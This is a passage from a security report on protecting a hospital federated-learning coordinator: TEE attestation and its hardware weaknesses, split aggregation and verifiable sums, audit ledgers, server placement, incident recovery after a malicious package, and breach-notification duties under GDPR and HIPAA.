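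VerifiableFL's prototype used FLARE 2.2.1, which is also in the affected range. VerifiableFL's design limits the damage because FLARE runs outside the exclaves, where it schedules the work but cannot sign records. However, the exclaves still have to unpack what FLARE sends them, so a similar flaw in the unpacking code would undermine the records. A smaller attested program has fewer places for such flaws and less code to review.

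Someone also has to review the software being measured. Rizzini and colleagues stress that a matching measurement does not establish that the program does what its users intended. If the coordinator's build included a malicious library, anyone who calculated the expected measurement from the finished image would approve the malware too. Google publishes its access policies, but an independent expert may not have read them. Daly, Eichner and colleagues warned in 2024 that the policies must stay simple enough for people to interpret. The hospitals would do well to name a reviewer for each server release and refuse any measurement that the reviewer has not signed.

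### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation also requires trust in the processor's manufacturer and in the secrecy of its signing keys. Researchers broke several current TEEs in 2025 and 2026.

The TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks, both from 2025, can extract secrets using a small device that an attacker inserts between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both exploit the way current server TEEs encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If "yes" always becomes 3f7a at one address and "no" becomes 91c2, an observer can learn to tell them apart without the encryption key. TEE.fail collects these encrypted values, while Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same physical memory.

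*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered an Intel TDX key used to certify attestation. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites other attacks from the same period: Heracles on AMD's SEV-SNP, TDXploit on Intel's TDX, and WireTap on the server version of SGX, an older Intel technology.

AMD has mitigated some aspects of memory attacks, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, because manufacturers would have to redesign the processor's encryption engine. Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted these attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

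The need for physical access protects better against a compromised coordinator than against a malicious one. An intruder who breaks in over the internet cannot insert a device into the server, but a malicious operator with the server in its own building can. The intruder might still buy a similar server, extract its attestation key and use it to sign false reports. A hospital that accepts reports from any genuine chip would accept these too. Its verifier should therefore accept reports only from specific machines in a data centre whose operator is independent of the coordinator.

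*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software attack that needs no physical access. It runs unauthorised code on the security processor in AMD's "Milan" generation of server chips and extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could sign a report for any program. This is a serious problem for VerifiableFL, which tolerates leaks from every part of the machine except the security processor. Some of VerifiableFL's tests ran on Milan chips. A hospital's verifier can refuse reports from Milan chips, but only after researchers have made the flaw public.

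For these reasons, the hospitals should keep secure aggregation when they adopt attestation. If the attested server receives only masked updates, an attacker who breaks the TEE still has to defeat the masks. Attestation makes it harder for an intruder to replace the server's program with one that sends inconsistent models or invents participants.

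## Limiting the damage from a compromised coordinator and recovering from it

Attestation, signatures and code review make a break-in less likely, but the hospitals also need to prepare for one that succeeds. The harm depends largely on how many powers the intruder gets at once.

### Dividing the coordinator's powers

The hospitals could give each power to a different party or machine:

| Power | Holder | What an intruder with only this power could do |
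|---|---|---|
| Issuing certificates | Hospital A, on an offline machine | Enrol a false site |
| Approving jobs | Reviewers at two hospitals, each with a signing key | Approve a harmful job, but only with both keys |
| Combining updates | The coordinator's server | Falsify the model and read any unmasked update |
| Releasing code | The coordinator's build service, with hospital B's approval | Build a bad image that the sites refuse to run |

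Under this arrangement, an intruder on the aggregation server could still ruin the model, but could not easily run new code at the sites that hold patient records, because each site would accept only jobs that both reviewers had signed.

The division has to extend to accounts and software. Four machines give little protection if one administrator can log in to all of them, or if they all install the same new packages every night. The division also slows urgent fixes, which may need people at three institutions. Each role therefore needs a deputy, and each deputy's key is another that an attacker could steal.

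### Splitting aggregation between several machines

The hospitals can also divide the work of combining updates. Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues (2021), in *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning*, presented an early design from IBM Research called TRUDA. It replaces the central server with several aggregators, three in the prototype, each inside a TEE:

1. Before training, the participants agree on a random map that assigns each of the model's parameters to one aggregator.
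2. In every round, each participant splits its update according to the map and shuffles each part. A shared secret key determines the order, which changes every round.
3. Each aggregator averages the parts it receives without knowing which parameter is which.
4. The participants undo the shuffling and reassemble the model.

This works because federated averaging handles each parameter separately, and all participants shuffle in the same way.

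The researchers tested the design against three published attacks that reconstruct training images from updates. Given the complete update, two of the attacks produced recognisable copies of 66.6% and 83.7% of 1,000 small images. With only 60% of the update, or with all of it in shuffled order, they produced none. The third attack, on 50 larger images, also failed. All three attacks need a complete update in the right order, so an attacker who adapted them to fragments might do better. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes earlier work on a related form of shuffling, in which an attacker could still link parameters to the participant that sent them. That attack required strong assumptions, including prior knowledge of the participant's data.

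The overhead was moderate in most tests:

| Training task | Participants | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, averaging | 4 | 40% |
| Handwritten digits, median instead of average | 4 | 45% |
| Small colour photographs | 4 | 16% |
| Small colour photographs | 8 | 4% |
| Scanned documents | 8 | 16% |

With homomorphic encryption, TRUDA was 4% faster than a single server because the aggregators processed smaller pieces in parallel. Its accuracy was lower on the documents (83.50% against 86.19%) but 3 to 5 percentage points higher on the photographs. Splitting an average does not change its value, so the accuracy differences probably come from randomness in training.

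*DeTA* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2024) develops the design further and reports the same measurements. In DeTA, the participants control the service that checks the aggregators' attestation reports and keep the shuffling keys in their own systems, which removes two powers that a compromised coordinator could otherwise abuse.

TRUDA assumes that the aggregators follow the protocol, while DeTA also considers attackers who tamper with the aggregation and relies on attestation to keep them out. Neither lets participants check the result. An intruder who entered one aggregator after it passed attestation could falsify that aggregator's share of the model. The prototype's aggregators also ran the same software on the same processor model, so one flaw could have exposed all three.

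### What three aggregators do to the odds

TRUDA's aggregators see some real parameter values, whereas with additive secret sharing each aggregator sees only random numbers. A hospital with an update of 5 could choose two random shares, 62 and 71, and set the third to 72, because 62 + 71 + 72 = 205, which is 5 modulo 100. Each aggregator adds up the shares it receives from all the hospitals, and adding the three totals modulo 100 gives the sum of the updates.

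Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each aggregator, independently of the others. Reading an update requires all three aggregators, but corrupting the sum requires only one:

$$P(\text{read}) = 0.05^3 = 0.0125\%, \qquad P(\text{corrupt}) = 1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$$

Compared with a single server, the split makes it 400 times less likely that the attacker can read an update, but nearly three times as likely that the attacker can corrupt the model. The benefit for privacy also depends heavily on independence:

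| Arrangement | Chance of reading an update | Chance of corrupting the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One aggregator | 5% | 5% |
| Three independent aggregators | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Three that share one fifth of their risk | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| Three that run the same flawed image | About 5% | About 5% |

In the third row, one percentage point of each aggregator's 5% risk comes from something all three share, such as a base image. This overlap makes an attacker about 80 times as likely to be able to read an update as if the aggregators were fully independent. Three copies of the same image protect privacy hardly better than one. Splitting therefore requires different operators or different software, preferably both, and a separate check on the sum.

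Two-operator systems already exist for simpler statistics. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes one from 2020 that measured how well COVID-19 exposure alerts were working. Phones split each value between two servers run by different organisations. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* presents a newer service that uses the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). According to the IETF (2026), the internet standards body developing DAP, neither server sees a measurement in the clear as long as at least one follows the protocol.

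Geoghegan (2024), in *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, explains that a detailed specification lets separate teams run the servers, possibly with separate implementations. This would address the problem of a shared image. The specification was still a draft when Patton, Pitman and colleagues (2026) published its twentieth numbered revision, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, on 21 October.

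### Detecting a false sum

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) splits each update into three shares and stores two of them on each of three servers. Because every share is on two servers, the servers can compare hashes and detect one that has added an error. But any two servers can reconstruct an update. If each server has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3$, or 0.725%. This is 58 times the risk when each server holds only one share and all three are needed to reconstruct an update.

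*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) describes a way for participants to check the servers' sum of their updates. The participants share a secret key that neither of the two servers knows in full. Each participant multiplies its update by the key to get a tag, and the servers add up the tags without seeing them. If the key is 3 and the updates are 5, 7 and 9, the tags are 15, 21 and 27, which add up to 63. The correct sum of the updates, 21, times 3 is also 63. If a server changed the sum to 24, the product would be 72 and the participants would reject it. The real key has one number for each parameter and changes every round. For 20,000 parameters, the check took 9.5 milliseconds.

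The check fails if the two servers collude, or if an intruder on one server also steals the key from a participant. It also does not show that every hospital's update went into the sum. A server could falsely report that hospital B's share never arrived, and the tag would match the smaller sum. In the version for weighted averages, the tag also covers the total weight, so the hospitals could notice that the number of records had fallen from 100,000 to 80,000.

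*PRoVeFL* uses two servers, and if a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops. In *EIFL* (2026), which needs only one server, the participants recover the combined result together, and each accepts it only if it matches a cryptographic commitment. An intruder could still prevent training from finishing by triggering failures, but an interrupted round is much easier to recover from than a corrupted model.

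### Public records and designs without a coordinator

*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) keeps the coordinator but records its decisions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract, a program on the ledger, stores the training rules, the digest of each update and new model, and the list of updates that the coordinator included. Participants pay deposits, which they lose if they reserve a place and send nothing usable. The model files stay in ordinary storage.

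An auditor can later fetch the updates, repeat the averaging and compare digests. The coordinator can still publish a false model, but it leaves evidence. In tests with $N$ participants and $R$ rounds, the number of transactions was

$$T = 2 + R(2N + 2) + N$$

Twelve rounds with 200 participants required 5,026 transactions, which used 829.7 million units of gas, the measure of computing work on Ethereum-type ledgers. Five hospitals would need only 151 transactions for 12 rounds. The tests ran on a local ledger and did not measure the delays of a public one.

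AuditFL's auditors need to see unmasked updates, so a hospital federation that masks them would have to adapt the audit. It could also leave out the deposits and rewards, because its five members are known institutions with contracts between them.

Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, propose replacing the single coordinator with a committee on a purpose-built blockchain. The committee would publish proofs that it combined the updates correctly. Changes to the rules would take effect only after a waiting period, so an intruder could not quietly lower the minimum group size for the next round. They have not built the system, and they report that fewer than five blockchain-based federated learning systems have moved from proof of concept to sustained operation at meaningful scale.

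| | AuditFL | Committee design |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the coordinator | Records its decisions | Replaces it with a committee |
| Reported cost | 829.7 million gas for 200 participants and 12 rounds | Estimated $0.001 per round for 10,000 participants |
| New software to trust | Smart contract, ledger and file storage | Custom blockchain, consensus software and proof system |
| Main assumption | Attackers control less than half of the ledger's staked currency | Fewer than a third of the committee members are faulty |

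A committee of five hospitals could tolerate one faulty member. If each hospital has an independent 5% chance of compromise, the chance that two or more are compromised is about 2.3%, compared with 5% for one server. That is a small gain for a lot of new code, and it disappears if all five run the same flawed consensus software. For five institutions that know one another, a signed log with a copy at each hospital seems a better choice than either blockchain.

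### Where to put the server

A server inside one hospital could give an intruder a route to that hospital's other systems. In *Placing the Control Plane*, a study of federated learning across three British supercomputers, Wright, Day and colleagues (2026) put the server on a small rented cloud machine outside all three sites. They did so mainly because supercomputers run jobs for a limited time and do not accept incoming connections, but this placement also limits the damage if the server is compromised.

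The sites opened all the connections. The server accepted traffic only from the three systems' known addresses and required a valid certificate for each connection, so a stolen certificate would have worked only from one of those addresses. The program that holds a site's credentials and directs its training stayed inside the site. Wright and colleagues leave it to the participating sites to decide who operates the server and who may see the updates.

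A compromised server can send malicious jobs even to a site that allows only outbound connections, because the jobs travel back over a connection the site has opened. The server's outgoing traffic needs limits too. Restricting it to the five hospitals would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending out stolen credentials. The nightly build needs internet access, so it should run on a different machine.

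The study also shows why pausing a federation can waste computing time. One system had no graphics processors and took about nine minutes per round for training that the other two finished in seconds. The faster machines were idle for nearly 90% of the run, though this figure is extreme because the systems were deliberately mismatched. During an investigation, sites would have to keep such machines idle or give them up and queue for them again.

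### The order of recovery

Suppose the hospitals' coordinator discovers on 27 March that the image it built on 24 March contained the malicious LiteLLM version. The federation runs one round a day, and round 40 was the last before the bad build. Recovery should go in this order:

1. **Stop the rounds.** Each hospital disconnects its own node, because an intruder could make the coordinator ignore a request to stop.
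2. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the server's memory, disks, logs and checkpoints before restarting anything. They also suspend the nightly rebuild, which could overwrite the image they need to examine.
3. **Revoke certificates and other credentials.** Staff revoke every exposed credential at once, since Trivy's attackers benefited from a gradual replacement. If the intruder could have reached the root key, each hospital removes the old root certificate from its own systems.
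4. **Rebuild from verified sources.** Staff use clean machines and package versions with known digests, and create new keys only after the rebuild. A backup from 25 March might contain the intruder's backdoor.
5. **Identify the affected rounds.** Stored SBOMs show when the bad package arrived, and the round records show which models and updates passed through the server afterwards.
6. **Decide what to do with the model.** The hospitals can keep it, return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain from the beginning.

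In the fifth step, every round from 41 until the revocation is suspect, not only the round that ran on the bad image. The image from 25 March may have been clean, but the attacker could still have used credentials stolen the day before.

### Keeping, rolling back or retraining the model

The hospitals can keep the current model if they can verify the sums for all the suspect rounds and know that they ran the right training code on the right starting models. Otherwise, they should return to the round 40 checkpoint, provided its digest matches a copy held outside the coordinator. If the intruder may have altered the original starting model, every later checkpoint is suspect and the hospitals need to retrain from a verified starting model.

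The *Kerkoporta* experiment suggests that continuing with honest training is a poor substitute for rolling back. Zhou also warns that a backdoor in the initial model can survive federated training. Zhou's design prevents the servers from choosing a random starting model, but for pre-trained models it relies on trusted public sources such as Hugging Face. Models downloaded from these sources still need the same checks as any other checkpoint.

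AuditFL's failure tests give some idea of how much accuracy is lost by retraining without suspect contributions. With 50 participants and up to half of the updates made unusable in each round, final accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point. But the task, recognising handwritten digits, was easy, and there were many participants. Leaving out hospital C would remove 30% of the federation's records and perhaps most of its cases of a rare disease. None of these experiments tested recovery after an intruder had tampered with the server.

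Retraining is the safest choice when it is quick. TRUDA's document classifier took less than three hours to train for all 30 rounds, so a federation with a model of that size would gain little by debating at length which checkpoint to trust. A verified checkpoint is much more valuable for a model that takes months to train.

Repeating training rounds after a rollback releases more information about the same patients, so the hospitals must count both the original and the repeated rounds against their differential-privacy budget. A rollback also cannot undo the theft of updates or patient records that the intruder has already copied.

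### Who must notify whom

The coordinator usually handles data on the hospitals' behalf, while each hospital remains legally responsible for its own patients' data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, the coordinator is then a "processor" and must notify the hospitals of a personal data breach without undue delay. Each hospital, as a "controller", has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell patients if the risk to them is high. Hospitals that jointly decide how and why to use the data may be joint controllers, in which case they need an agreement on who does what.

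HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a similar chain of breach notices. A contractor that handles patient data must notify the hospital, which must notify the affected patients and the federal health department. Each must send its notices without unreasonable delay, and generally within 60 days of discovering the breach, although the hospital can report smaller breaches to the department annually.

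It may be unclear whether stolen model updates count as personal data. This could depend on whether someone can reconstruct records from them, so the hospitals need to know which updates were masked and how large the training batches were. If the intruder ran code at a hospital, that hospital also has to investigate its own systems.

The hospitals' agreement should cover the cases that these laws leave open:

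| Who | Whom to tell | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator | All five hospitals at the same time | Suspect dates, images, jobs and credentials |
| A hospital that finds an intruder | The coordinator and the other four hospitals | Which of its credentials the intruder could have used |
| The coordinator | The software's maintainers and the package registry | The flaw or malicious package |
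| Whoever released the model | Everyone who uses it | Which versions to stop using |

A short contractual deadline for the coordinator's first warning, such as 24 hours, would leave the hospitals time to meet their own deadlines. The coordinator should give the warning by telephone to named contacts, because an intruder on its systems may be able to read or block its email.
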